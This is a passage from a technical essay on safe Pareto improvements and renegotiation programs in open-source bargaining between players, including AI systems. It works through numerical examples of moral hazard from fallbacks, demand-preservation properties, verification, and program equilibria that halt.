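Player 1 believes that player 2 is one of two opponents. Both start by allowing player 1 only a little more than 1 and allow more in each round:

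- A generous opponent, with probability b, raises player 1's limit by 0.2 per round and allows 3 in the last round.
- A strict opponent, with probability 1 − b, raises the limit by 0.19 per round and allows 2.9 in the last round. In that round, it also refuses any outcome worth less than 1.1 to itself.

The table shows the outcome of player 1's program against each of them and against a player 2 who uses its mirror image.

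| After round | Generous opponent | Strict opponent | Mirror-image program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.01 | 1.19, 1.01 | 1.01, 1.01 |
| 5 | 2, 1.05 | 1.95, 1.05 | 1.05, 1.05 |
| 9 | 2.8, 1.09 | 2.71, 1.09 | 1.09, 1.09 |
| 10 | 2.9, 1.1 or slightly better for player 1 | 2.9, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Against the generous opponent, the final limits of 3 and 1.1 add up to more than 4, so the players can't both reach them. The selection function then picks an efficient outcome that gives player 1 between 2.9 and 2.91.

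By conceding 0.1, player 1 therefore expects at least 2.9. Suppose player 1 concedes less. The generous opponent might then give player 1 as much as 3, but the last round with the strict opponent fails and leaves player 1 with at most the 2.71 from round 9. The expected payoff is at most

3b + 2.71(1 − b) = 2.71 + 0.29b,

which is below 2.9 when b < 0.19/0.29, or about 0.66. Conceding more than 0.1 can't help against either opponent, since the strict one never allows player 1 more than 2.9 and the generous one would have accepted less.

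If player 2 has the mirrored beliefs, both players make the small concession. Their sets overlap and both players gain in every round, but they finish at (1.1, 1.1) instead of the available (2, 2).

The threshold for b depends on the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, player 1 loses much less if the last round fails, because player 1 already has 2.881 from round 99. Conceding less than 0.1 is then worth up to 2.881 + 0.119b, so the small concession is better only if b is below about 0.16. For K rounds, the threshold is 19/(19 + K). For each K there is a small enough b, and the proposition doesn't require a single set of beliefs that works for every K.

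If b is above the threshold, the result is no better, because player 1 concedes nothing and two such players stop at exactly (1, 1). The proof includes the strict opponent only to give player 1 a reason to concede something, so that the players make progress in every round.

The published proof needs one small correction. In it, the strict opponent accepts any last-round payoff at least as high as what it already has. Player 1 could therefore cap player 2 at 1.01 throughout and still get 2.9, so conceding 0.1 would not be optimal. To fix this, the opponent has to require at least 1.1, as it does here.

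### Opponents who look for weakness

The calculation also assumes that player 1 treats both opponents alike, but player 1's program can read player 2's and identify which opponent it faces. It can concede nothing to the generous opponent and get 3, or concede 0.1 to the strict one and get 2.9. Each is the best possible result against that opponent, whatever b is.

The proposition still holds, because player 1's beliefs then give no guidance on how to treat any program other than the two player 1 expected. Player 2's actual program is neither of these. If both players make only the small concession to unexpected programs, they still end up at (1.1, 1.1), and neither has chosen badly given their own beliefs.

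But this weakens the example. The argument that players reach the PMM assumes that they accept more outcomes whenever doing so leaves their expected payoff unchanged. Player 1 should then accept every improvement from an opponent whom player 1 considers impossible, since this doesn't lower player 1's expected payoff. If both players did this, they would reach an efficient outcome.

Other beliefs give player 1 a definite reason to hold back from everyone. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is probably stubborn and will allow player 1 at most 1.1 whatever player 1 does, but with probability 0.1 is an opportunist who examines player 1's program. If the program would let some opponent get more than 1.1, the opportunist bargains like the opponent who would get the most. Otherwise it accepts (2.9, 1.1).

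| Player 1's policy | Stubborn opponent (probability 0.9) | Opportunist (probability 0.1) | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never allow anyone more than 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 2.9, 1.1 | 1.28 |
| Accept (1.1, 2.9) from stubborn opponents | 1.1, 2.9 | 1.1, 2.9 | 1.1 |

Player 1 loses nothing by accepting (1.1, 2.9) against a stubborn opponent. But an opportunist would notice this and act stubborn too, so player 1 does better by never allowing an opponent more than 1.1. This holds for any positive chance that the opponent is an opportunist. If both players reason this way, each is the stubborn opponent the other expected, and they finish at (1.1, 1.1), an outcome each thought 90% likely. With K rounds, they can get there in K equal steps.

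These beliefs also fit the assumptions of Theorem 3. The opportunist reacts only to offers above 1.1, and the PMP adds such offers only if player 2 would have received that much anyway.

### How much the result establishes

Proposition 5 shows that some beliefs leave players near the PMM, but not how common such beliefs are. In the proof's example, player 1 is certain of getting at least 2.9 but gets 1.1, so the beliefs are badly wrong. The example with the opportunist requires much less error, but it also requires an opponent who searches for concessions and a player who worries about meeting one.

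*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives an informal reason why a player might expect a very generous opponent. In the Costly War game, suppose Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will almost certainly agree to replace war with Aliceland's favourite outcome, where Aliceland gets the whole territory. Bobbesia might agree to this if it expects its own aggressive bargaining to succeed, so that the replacement would rarely happen. It might also expect that, whenever bargaining did fail, Aliceland would have insisted on the whole territory anyway. Aliceland then does best to insist on the whole territory. If Bobbesia reasons the same way about its own favourite outcome, neither country offers the other anything better than the PMM.

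Beliefs that satisfy Theorem 3's assumptions aren't necessarily reasonable either. In the published proof, the opponents that player 1 considers possible have renegotiation sets that don't depend on player 1's. They therefore satisfy the assumptions trivially and can't punish an extension. The essay originally called its assumptions about beliefs mild, but *Update for readers*, a version revised in July 2026, calls them "arguably strong". If the assumptions fail, the players may not even reach the PMM. Proposition 5 shows that when the assumptions hold, players can still fail to get much more than the PMM.

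### What would make the outcome efficient

One round would be enough to reach an efficient outcome under a stronger version of the assumption that opponents won't punish an extension. Suppose players were certain that opponents wouldn't accept less in response to any added improvement on the original outcome, including the fair coin toss, and not just the PMP. Each player could then add all these improvements without risk, by the argument used for Theorem 3. If both players added all improvements on the same original outcome, the agreement set would contain every one of them, and the selected outcome would be efficient.

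It is hard to justify such certainty, since player 2 can gain by refusing slot 1 once player 1 also accepts the coin toss.

Players can reach an efficient outcome without being certain, as long as their beliefs lead them to hold out for compatible amounts. In the Scheduling Game, if player 1 holds out for 2.2 and player 2 for 1.8, the total is 4 and both can get what they want. In the proof's example, both hold out for 2.9, which adds up to 5.8. More rounds don't make these amounts compatible if each player expects the other to do most of the conceding.

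Writing a minimum gain into the procedure would not help much either. Suppose every round had to raise both payoffs by 0.1 until the outcome was efficient. Starting from (1, 1), the players would reach (2, 2) after ten rounds. But if player 1 expects to get 2.9 by conceding 0.1, they would have no reason to submit such a program, because after two rounds player 2 would already have 1.2, leaving player 1 at most 2.8.

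DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which conditions on beliefs are necessary and sufficient for efficiency. The essay on open-source bargaining lists the same question as future work and describes the PMM guarantee as a partial answer because it limits how inefficient the outcome can be.

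## Whether a fallback makes opponents demand more

The guarantees so far describe what renegotiation adds to fixed default programs. But players also choose their defaults, and a player who expects a clash to end in slot 3 has less reason to avoid one. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people insured against a loss take less care to prevent it.

### What a clash costs

Without a fallback in the Scheduling Game, demanding slot 1 is worth 3q to player 1 and conceding is worth 1, where q is the chance that player 2 yields. Now suppose every clash ends in slot 3, at (1, 1). Demanding is then worth

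3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

and conceding is still worth 1. Demanding is better for every positive q, so even a 1% chance that player 2 will yield is enough.

A weaker fallback has a weaker effect. Let c be the payoff player 1 expects from a clash. It lies between 0 and 1 if the fallback is worse than slot 3, or if only some opponents accept it. Demanding beats conceding when 3q + c(1 − q) > 1, which means

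q > (1 − c)/(3 − c).

| Expected payoff from a clash (c) | Player 1 demands if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Player 2 can do the same calculation. An opponent who used to yield to avoid a mismatch now gets 1 from yielding and 1 from the fallback, so has no reason to yield. If both players always demand, they meet in slot 3 every time.

Whether this leaves them worse off depends on how often they would have clashed without the fallback. Suppose their demands would have been compatible 80% of the time, with slots 1 and 2 equally likely. Each player's expected payoff would then have been 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Adding a fallback raises this to 1.8 if their demands stay the same, but lowers it to 1 if both players always demand. In the second case, both would have been better off without renegotiation.

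The fallback is easier to defend if mismatches are disastrous. If a mismatch were worth −20 to each player, and they mismatched only one time in twenty, each would expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. Getting slot 3 every time would then be an improvement, even though the players would never get their favourite slots.

### What Theorem 3 holds fixed

None of this contradicts Theorem 3 of DiGiovanni and colleagues, which shows that, for any fixed beliefs about the opponent, a player's program does at least as well with the PMP-extension as without it. The values 3q and 1 + 2q come from different beliefs. The value is 3q if player 1 expects insistent opponents to offer no fallback, and 1 + 2q if player 1 expects all of them to offer one.

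Suppose q = 0.2. If nobody knows about renegotiation, player 1 concedes, and player 2 gets 3. If everyone renegotiates to slot 3 after a clash, player 1 demands slot 1, and player 2 gets 1 whether they yield or insist. In each situation, player 1 loses nothing by adding the extension to their best default. The theorem doesn't compare the two situations, and player 2 would much prefer the first.

The definition of an SPI has the same limit, because it guarantees only that nobody does worse than with the same original programs. According to DiGiovanni, an SPI might not itself raise anyone's demands, but players may choose higher demands as inputs to it. Their counterparts will anticipate this and may refuse to take part.

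### Three reasons to refuse

DiGiovanni's agenda distinguishes three risks that could lead a player to refuse an SPI. The table applies each risk to an example in which player 1 plans to submit "always slot 1" and considers adding slot 3 as a fallback.

| Risk | Example | Player 1's payoff | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants demand more | Player 2 would have yielded, but now insists and takes the fallback | 1 instead of 3 | Offer the fallback only to opponents who don't demand more |
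| Non-participants demand more | Player 2 would have yielded, but now insists and has no fallback | 0 instead of 3 | Assume that players don't expect this |
| Players insist on different SPIs | Player 2 accepts only slot 2 after a clash | 0 instead of 1 | Accept overlapping sets of outcomes |

Renegotiation sets address the risk of disagreement over SPIs. The other two risks are harder to tell apart because both involve an opponent bargaining harder in response to player 1's willingness to renegotiate. Player 1 can deter participants from doing this by making the fallback conditional on their not doing so. This can't deter non-participants, who would never have received the fallback anyway, so the theory needs a separate assumption about what players believe about non-participants.

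Algorithm 1 automatically withholds the fallback from aggressive participants. Each default program takes only the other player's default as input, not the renegotiation code around it, so it can't demand more from renegotiators than from anyone else. Player 2 could write a program that insists on slot 2 against renegotiators and yields to other players. But this program wouldn't have the form of a renegotiation program, so player 1's program would treat it as an ordinary program and offer it no fallback. DiGiovanni defends the belief assumptions with this kind of reasoning, arguing that an opponent who bargains harder against SPI users loses the fallback that would have made doing so safe.

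### Finnveden's objection

Algorithm 2 gives players another way to be aggressive, because a player's renegotiation set may depend on the other player's renegotiation function. Player 2 can keep the same default program but accept fewer outcomes when renegotiating. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the PMP-extension offers its fallback to anyone who uses a program of this kind. An opponent therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

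Suppose the defaults have clashed. Player 2 accepts slots 2 and 3 and is deciding whether to accept slot 1 as well. Player 1 accepts slot 1 and, with probability q, also accepts slot 2 from opponents who refuse slot 1. If player 1 hasn't extended their set, refusing slot 1 is worth 3q to player 2, and accepting it is worth 1. If player 1 has extended it, player 2 still gets slot 3 when refusing slot 1 fails to win slot 2, so refusing is worth 1 + 2q. Because the extension makes refusing more valuable, the moral hazard has moved from the default programs to the renegotiation sets.

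With q = 0.2, player 2 accepts slot 1 if player 1 hasn't extended and refuses it if player 1 has. If player 1 is unwilling to accept slot 2, the extension lowers player 1's payoff from 3 to 1. Assumption 8 excludes opponents who respond like this.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* defends the assumption on the grounds that an opponent who made player 1 worse off in this way would also be worse off, so the punishment would be pointless. But in the example, player 2 gets 1 whether it accepts or refuses slot 1, even if it reads player 1's whole program and knows that player 1 will never accept slot 2. Refusing lowers player 1's payoff by two units and leaves player 2's unchanged. If player 2 is unsure what player 1 will accept and can't make the set depend on it, refusing is strictly better for player 2.

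An opponent can gain even with full information. For example, the flexible opponent, player 2, could refuse the partial concession to trigger player 1's offer of slot 3. Player 2 could get the same payoff of 1 by extending their own set, which would give player 1 2.1 instead of 1, but they have no selfish reason to prefer that option.

### Making the offer conditional

The proposed fix is to add the projection only for opponents who don't respond by bargaining harder. For instance, player 1's program could compute player 2's renegotiation set twice, once in response to player 1's original function and once in response to the extended one. It would add the projection only if player 2 still accepts everything they would have accepted in response to the original function. In the example with q = 0.2, player 2 accepts slot 1 in response to the original function but not the extended one, so player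 1 withdraws slot 3. Refusing slot 1 is again worth only 3q = 0.6, and player 2 does better by accepting it.

A formal version needs care because player 1's extended function now depends on how player 2 responds to it, and player 2's response may depend on what the extended function does. It has to define both without circularity. It also has to ensure that when both players' offers are conditional, both offers are actually made, instead of each player waiting for the other to qualify.

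DiGiovanni writes that the repair appears straightforward but its formal details still need checking, and lists a reworked Algorithm 2 among the agenda's research goals. In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is behind the agenda, still presented the 2025 version of the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues on its website. The conditional offer is therefore a plausible proposal, but no published theorem replaces Theorem 3.

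Even a working version would miss one way that fallbacks can make opponents demand more. Suppose player 2 refuses slot 1 from everyone, whether or not their program is extended, because player 2 expects most opponents to offer slot 3. Player 1's program compares two responses and finds no difference, so it makes the offer. Player 2 has bargained harder because fallbacks exist, but hasn't treated player 1 any worse for offering one.

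### Three ways to keep demands the same

DiGiovanni defines three properties that separate these cases. They apply to a combination of an SPI f and the original programs p that the players actually put into it. Write d(pᵢ) for the demands that player i's program makes. The properties are:

- *Demand preservation.* Applying the SPI doesn't change anyone's demands, so d(f(p)ᵢ) = d(pᵢ) for each player i.
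- *Participation independence.* The SPI preserves demands, and each player would have chosen the same original program if the others had used their original programs instead of the transformed ones.
- *Foreknowledge independence.* The SPI preserves demands, and each player would have chosen the same original program if they had believed that the others would use their original programs.

The agenda calls these working definitions and leaves "demands" somewhat informal. A renegotiation program's demands are those of its default. This makes the definitions easy to apply to Algorithm 1, but they don't cover the case in Finnveden's objection, where a player keeps the same default but accepts fewer outcomes in renegotiation.

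The earlier negotiation over a successor's values, where agent A demands 50% and agent B demands 80%, shows how the properties differ. The SPI preserves these demands and only replaces B's doomsday device with takeover attempts when the demands clash.

Whether the combination has the other two properties depends on why B demands 80%. To put numbers on this, suppose each percentage point is worth 1, the takeover attempts are worth 30 to each agent, and the device is worth −100 to each. B is sure that A would agree to an even split and thinks A would accept an 80% demand with probability 0.6. B's expected payoffs are then:

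| B demands | If A renegotiates | If A doesn't renegotiate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 | 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = 8 |

Suppose B is confident that A will renegotiate, and so demands 80%. The agents submit their programs simultaneously, so B would have made the same demand if A had left out the renegotiation clause. B's choice therefore satisfies participation independence. But if B had known beforehand that A wouldn't renegotiate, B would have demanded 50%, so the choice violates foreknowledge independence. In a simpler case from DiGiovanni with the same structure, a player demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other participates, but would have demanded 50% if they had known in advance that the other wouldn't participate.

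For A, who in fact refuses to take less than 50%, the difference is large:

| | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|
| B demands 80%, A renegotiates | 30, 30 |
| B demands 80%, A doesn't renegotiate | −100, −100 |
| B demands 50% | 50, 50 |

Given B's demand, A is much better off renegotiating. But both agents would have been even better off if B had not counted on the fallback.

### Which property to insist on

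Under participation independence, B's demands don't depend on whether A participates, so A's bargaining position is no worse than if A had refused. A therefore has no reason to stay out for fear that B will demand more of participants. According to DiGiovanni, this property and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough for each player to prefer SPIs when players commit simultaneously.

In that setting, participation independence is also easy to achieve. Players choose their programs without seeing each other's, so one player's participation can't affect the other's choice, and a renegotiation program makes its default demands in any case. Participation independence is harder to achieve for players who can see what others have done before they choose. The essay on open-source bargaining mentions unpublished work on a rule for such players, under which each player uses the default they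 would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiates with opponents whose defaults also follow the rule. The argument that players would adopt this rule needs stronger assumptions about beliefs.

DiGiovanni is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, but reports that some researchers consider it important. Its main attraction is protection when other systems refuse to participate in an SPI. An AI system that has raised its demands because it expects a fallback is more likely to end up in conflict with those systems. Developers avoid this added risk if they give the system the ability to use an SPI but keep its demands as they would have been without one.

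The Scheduling Game shows how this can happen. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will yield with probability 0.2 and, independently, will renegotiate to slot 3 with probability 0.6. Demanding slot 1 then has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, so player 1 demands it. But there is a 32% chance that player 2 insists and doesn't renegotiate, which gives payoffs of (0, 0). Without renegotiation, player 1 would have conceded, and a player 2 who insists would have met player 1 in slot 2, with payoffs of (1, 3).

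Foreknowledge independence requires players to give up a profitable opportunity. Player 1 would have to concede for a payoff of 1 when demanding is worth 1.08, and B would have to take 50 instead of an expected 60. An opponent also can't check for it by reading the program, since "demand 80%" has the same text whatever B knew when choosing it. Checking would require evidence about B's reasons, or about what B would have done otherwise. So a player may benefit from promising foreknowledge independence but have no good way to make the promise believable.

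### The caravan and the bandits

DiGiovanni traces the idea of foreknowledge independence partly to an objection by Kovarik, who argues that SPIs rest on an unrealistic framing in which players send out representatives whose way of bargaining is fixed, and only then apply the SPI. Kovarik compares this to a fairy who appears after the representatives have left and offers everyone a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. Players who didn't suspect she existed couldn't have prepared for her, but in practice, players may know about SPIs long before they choose their representatives.

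His example is a merchant's caravan that bandits may ambush. Without an SPI, the bandits attack armed, and a caravan that resists loses its goods and suffers injuries. With the SPI, the bandits attack unarmed, and the caravan is supposed to respond as if they were armed. The merchant and the bandit leader choose their instructions beforehand. Each cell gives the merchant's payoff first.

| | Armed ambush | Unarmed ambush |
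|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Disarming helps both sides in both rows. In the first, fewer goods get trampled, and in the second, nobody gets hurt and the caravan keeps its goods. The change is therefore an SPI if the merchant's instructions are fixed. But a merchant who knows that the bandits will come unarmed gets 9 by ordering the caravan to resist and only 4 by ordering it to give in. The bandits can't do better by going back to weapons, because that would turn their −1 into −2. Resistance and an unarmed ambush are therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have got if neither side had heard of SPIs.

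Few readers will feel sorry for the bandits, who will give up banditry if they can earn 1 as farmers. But Kovarik also considers rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and collect payment from the merchant. The payoffs are the same, except that the merchant gets −1 by travelling without the rangers' protection. Once the merchant starts resisting payment, the rangers leave and the merchant stops trading. The payoffs fall from (3, 3) to (0, 1), so both are worse off.

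The result depends on the wider situation. If the merchant can see beforehand whether the bandits will be armed, the bandits do better to refuse the SPI, because refusing makes the caravan give in. If the same parties meet repeatedly, the merchant may keep giving in to unarmed bandits for fear that they will bring weapons next time. But Kovarik also points out that demands can change without anyone planning it. Merchants who happen to employ bolder guards will earn more once ambushes are harmless, and over time they may displace the others.

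### Fixing the bargainer's incentives

Oesterheld replied that he and others were aware of the problem. The agenda quotes him as saying it would be problematic if someone planned to hand their resources in 20 years to an AI system with surrogate goals (goals that redirect threats away from what the agent originally valued) and made many decisions differently in the meantime because of those goals. But he thinks the problem is easy to avoid in some cases, such as when the interaction is isolated, or when an agent changes its goals immediately and bases all later decisions on the new ones.

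In his example, two people each send a lawyer to play a game for them. They sign a contract to pay the lawyers according to the payoffs of the modified game and to make no other payments. Even if the lawyers know that their clients don't care about some of the losses in that game, they still have an incentive to avoid those losses. If a client begs the lawyer never to give in, the lawyer has good reason to ignore the request.

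In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could have a lawyer choose the demand and pay the lawyer in proportion to the original payoffs. After a clash, player 1 gets 1 from the meeting in slot 3, but the lawyer gets nothing. The lawyer then compares 3q with 1 and demands slot 1 only if q is above 1/3, the same threshold as without a fallback. The moral hazard disappears because the lawyer doesn't benefit from the fallback.

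Oesterheld acknowledges that Player 1 could still hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place, but he thinks people may just hire their usual lawyer and may find it hard to tell how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovarik suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, though he agrees that one-off interactions may not have this problem. They still disagree mostly about how often players can choose a representative with the SPI in mind. The contract works if it covers every decision that affects the demand, which is more realistic for a single negotiation than for twenty years of preparation.

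### Opponents who notice only the label

Like players who hope to use the fallback, non-participants may also change their demands if they react to a coarse fact, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni credits this worry to James Faville and Finnveden, and concedes that the argument for the belief assumptions implicitly relies on players responding to fine-grained information about each other.

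Suppose player 2 doesn't renegotiate and looks only at whether player 1 does. Player 2 thinks half of renegotiators will concede slot 2 to an opponent who insists on it, but only a fifth of other players will. Yielding is worth 1 to player 2 against either group.

| Player 1 | Chance of conceding | Value to player 2 of insisting | Player 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiates | 50% | 1.5 | Insist |
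| Doesn't renegotiate | 20% | 0.6 | Yield |

Suppose player 1's default is "always slot 1". Without renegotiation code, player 1 gets 3. With it, player 2 mistakes player 1 for someone likely to concede and insists, so both get 0. Player 2 would have done better to yield here. But insisting against renegotiators gives a higher payoff on average, so a player who decides only by whether the opponent has renegotiation code has a reason to punish renegotiators.

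Player 2 may deliberately ignore the part of player 1's program that shows player 1 won't concede, because a player who yields to everyone who is visibly firm gives others a reason to be firm. DiGiovanni describes similar reasoning by two AI systems that could each commit to drop a 60% demand on finding that the other has made an incompatible one. Each may refuse to include this exception, because the other could exploit it by demanding a lot. A player who ignores the details of an opponent's program for this reason may still respond to a label that seems harder to exploit.

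The label could also work in a renegotiator's favour. If fallbacks make participants demand more, renegotiators will be less likely to concede than other players. If only one in ten renegotiators would concede, insisting against them is worth 0.3 to player 2, who yields instead. Players then have a reason to renegotiate just to seem unlikely to concede. Non-participants have a reason to treat renegotiators differently unless renegotiators are as likely to concede as everyone else. Foreknowledge independence would help keep the two groups equally likely to concede, since players wouldn't change their demands on joining an SPI, but conciliatory players might still be more likely to join.

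Player 1 can weigh this risk like the risk of meeting an opponent who yields only to the exact text "always slot 1". But opponents who require that exact text might disappear once players write more careful programs, while those who respond to the label have a reason to continue as long as it helps them predict who will concede.

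## What the commitments must reveal, and when they are made

Player 2 can respond to the details of player 1's program only if those details are visible. Algorithms 1 and 2 depend on this visibility and on several other assumptions about how players commit. DiGiovanni and colleagues call program games an idealised setting and leave open what happens if players can't read each other's code precisely, can't check whether it follows a template, or don't submit programs at all.

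| Requirement | Where the construction uses it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments bind | Every line that returns an action | A player can abandon a demand or an agreement |
| The other player can read them | The input p₂ | A program has to treat all opponents alike |
| Renegotiation programs are recognisable | Line 1 | Two renegotiators just play their defaults |
| The default inside is visible | Line 2 | Neither program can tell whether the demands clash |
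| Programs halt against each other | Line 2, and line 3 of Algorithm 2 | No action comes out |
| Payoffs are known | The choice of replacement outcomes | A replacement may leave someone worse off |
| Players choose independently | The proofs, which hold beliefs fixed | An offer to renegotiate may change what the other player submits |

### Binding and recognition

In the Scheduling Game, the players' demands need enforcing, but their agreement to meet in slot 3 does not, because neither player gains by going elsewhere alone. If player 1 could still change "always slot 1" after learning that player 2 is going to slot 2, player 1 would switch to slot 2, so player 2 would have no reason to yield to the demand.

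An agreement to replace a war with a lottery also needs enforcing. In the earlier example with fighting costs of 20, war was worth 40 to country A and 20 to country B. The country that loses the lottery gets nothing, so it would rather fight, and the war will still happen unless something prevents it.

A binding commitment is of little use here if the other side can't read it beforehand, because the renegotiation algorithms need the other program's text as an input. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead study promises that others can check only afterwards, by watching the game.

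Accepting a false renegotiation program is much worse than rejecting a genuine one. If player 1's program fails to recognize a genuine renegotiation program, the players get their default outcome and miss an improvement. But suppose country B writes a program that is mistaken for a renegotiation program, agrees to the lottery, and then sends its army anyway. Country A has stood down, so B takes the whole territory. It is therefore safer for line 1 to accept only programs that exactly match the agreed form.

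### What the other player would have demanded

Player 1 cannot decide whether to offer a fallback just by seeing what player 2 demands now. Suppose player 1's default is "always slot 1", and player 2 is one of two opponents who both accept slot 3 after a clash. The firm opponent insists on slot 2 against everyone, while the two-faced opponent insists on it only against players who offer a fallback and yields to the rest.

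| Player 2 | Against a renegotiator | Against anyone else | Player 1's payoff with a fallback | Player 1's payoff without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Insists | Insists | 1 | 0 |
| Two-faced | Insists | Yields | 1 | 3 |

Both types of opponent make the same demand of a renegotiator. If player 1 can't tell them apart and thinks the opponent is two-faced with probability x, offering the fallback is worth 1 and leaving it out is worth 3x. Player 1 offers it only if x is below 1/3.

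If player 1 can verify what each opponent would have done without the fallback, player 1's program can offer slot 3 only to the firm opponent. A two-faced player 2 then gets 0 by insisting instead of the 1 they would have gotten by yielding, so they no longer have a reason to be two-faced.

Algorithm 1 makes this easy to verify because its form allows only one default. DiGiovanni calls the general requirement "verifiable logical counterfactuals". A fixed program's code determines how it would respond to an input it never receives.

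Few real negotiators have code that shows whether they would have asked for just as much without the fallback. A diplomat may say that their country would have, but the other side has little to check this against. Someone with a copy of an AI model could run it with and without the fallback, but they would also have to know that the model behaves the same in a trial as in the real negotiation.

DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes the question of whether some SPIs can work without this kind of verification. One idea is to give an AI system a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it. Other parties might then only have to verify that its goals have changed, instead of working out what it would have demanded without the change.

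### Programs that never finish

A program that predicts another by running it may never finish. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that runs the other program and copies its action. Player 1's program starts player 2's, which starts player 1's again, and so on. A time limit would stop the loop but wouldn't produce cooperation. If each program defects after a million steps without an answer, both defect.

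Algorithm 1 avoids this loop by running only the defaults, but the loop can recur on line 3 of Algorithm 2, where each player's set-valued renegotiation function takes the other player's function as input. Suppose that after a mismatch, player 1's function includes slot 3 in its set if player 2's function does, and player 2's function has the same rule about player 1's. The program then can't compute either set without first computing the other.

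It would be consistent for both to accept slot 3 or for neither to, but running the code finds neither answer. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude such pairs by assuming that the programs halt, but this assumption doesn't give two players who write their functions separately a way to avoid them. The conditional offers that might repair the PMP-extension could run into the same problem, because each player's offer would depend on how the other responds to it.

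Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) breaks the loop by giving each program a small chance of not simulating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with that chance set at 5%, the program works like this:

1. With probability 0.05, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its input.
3. Copy whatever action it returns.

When the program meets a copy of itself, each simulation starts another unless it happens to stop at step 1. The chain has 20 levels on average and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last level returns "cooperate", and each level above copies that answer. Both players therefore cooperate for certain, even though each run relies on chance to finish.

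With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Someone who always defects against this program gets 3 in the 5% of cases where it cooperates blindly and 1 otherwise, or 1.1 on average. More generally, let ε be the chance of cooperating blindly and r the probability with which the opponent cooperates. The opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

This is highest at r = 1 whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by cooperating. But the program gets 0.95 against a defector, slightly less than the 1 it would get by defecting.

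The same method works for the two functions that each accept slot 3 only if the other does. If each accepts it outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise checks the other function, the chain of checks ends with an acceptance, and slot 3 enters both sets.

With three players, each program has to simulate the other two. At ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that Oesterheld's method doesn't generally work for three or more players, and generalises it using a source of randomness that all the programs share.

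Programs can also analyze each other's code without running it. Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) considers programs that search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. They cooperate if they find one and defect otherwise. The search always ends because there are finitely many proofs within that limit.

Löb's theorem explains how both programs can find such a proof even though each one's action depends on the other's. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both searches would find it and both programs would cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication, so it can also prove that both programs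 cooperate. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies if the programs search far enough. Checking every proof up to that length can take an enormous amount of computation, so simulation is usually more practical.

### Locking in a demand too early

The proofs about renegotiation also assume that players choose their programs independently. They needn't choose at the same time, but neither may learn about the other's choice before making their own. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60%. Both may do so and end up in conflict, even if each would have backed down had it seen the other's commitment first.

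Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a conflict is worth 10 to each system. If one system has visibly locked in a demand for 60%, the other accepts the remaining 40%. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource evenly. But each system needs time to verify what the other has done, and the other may lock in its own demand in the meantime.

| | The other locks in 60% meanwhile | The other doesn't |
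|---|---|---|
| Lock in 60% now | 10 | 60 |
| Wait | 40 | 50 |

If r is the chance that the other system locks in its demand during the delay, locking in is worth 60 − 50r and waiting is worth 50 − 10r. Locking in is better if r is below 1/4. If both systems estimate r at 20%, locking in looks slightly better to each, worth 50 rather than 48, so both lock in and each gets 10.

Each system could add the exception discussed earlier, which is to accept 40% if the other has made an incompatible demand. Whether adding it benefits a system depends on how likely the other is to exploit the exception by demanding more.

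Keep the 20% chance that the other system has locked in 60% regardless. Let t be the chance that it reads the first system's commitment, and would accept 40% from a rigid opponent but demands 80% from one with an exception. Suppose the exception then leaves the first system with 20. In all remaining cases, the first system gets its 60. Without the exception, it expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. With the exception, it expects

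0.2 × 40 + 20t + 60(0.8 − t) = 56 − 40t.

So the exception benefits the system only if t is below 15%. Above that, the system is better off making a rigid demand, even though this will sometimes lead to conflict.

A renegotiation program also reacts to incompatible demands, but it is harder to exploit, for two reasons given in DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026). An opponent who demands more because of the renegotiation clause loses the chance to renegotiate, and the two sides can replace the conflict with another outcome without either lowering its demand. Here, both systems could keep demanding 60% and replace the conflict with a less destructive contest worth, say, 30 to each.

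### When one player moves first

Suppose player 1 in the Scheduling Game submits a program and player 2 reads it before choosing. If player 1 submits the plain program "always slot 1", player 2 does best to choose slot 1 too, so player 1 gets 3 and there is no clash to renegotiate.

If player 1 adds slot 3 as a fallback, player 2 gets 1 from conceding and 1 from insisting on slot 2 and renegotiating. Player 1's payoff then depends on how player 2 breaks the tie, and may fall from 3 to 1. A fallback even slightly better for player 2 than slot 3 would make player 2 prefer to insist. Player 1 can be sure that player 2 will look before choosing, so player 1 has nothing to gain from offering a fallback.

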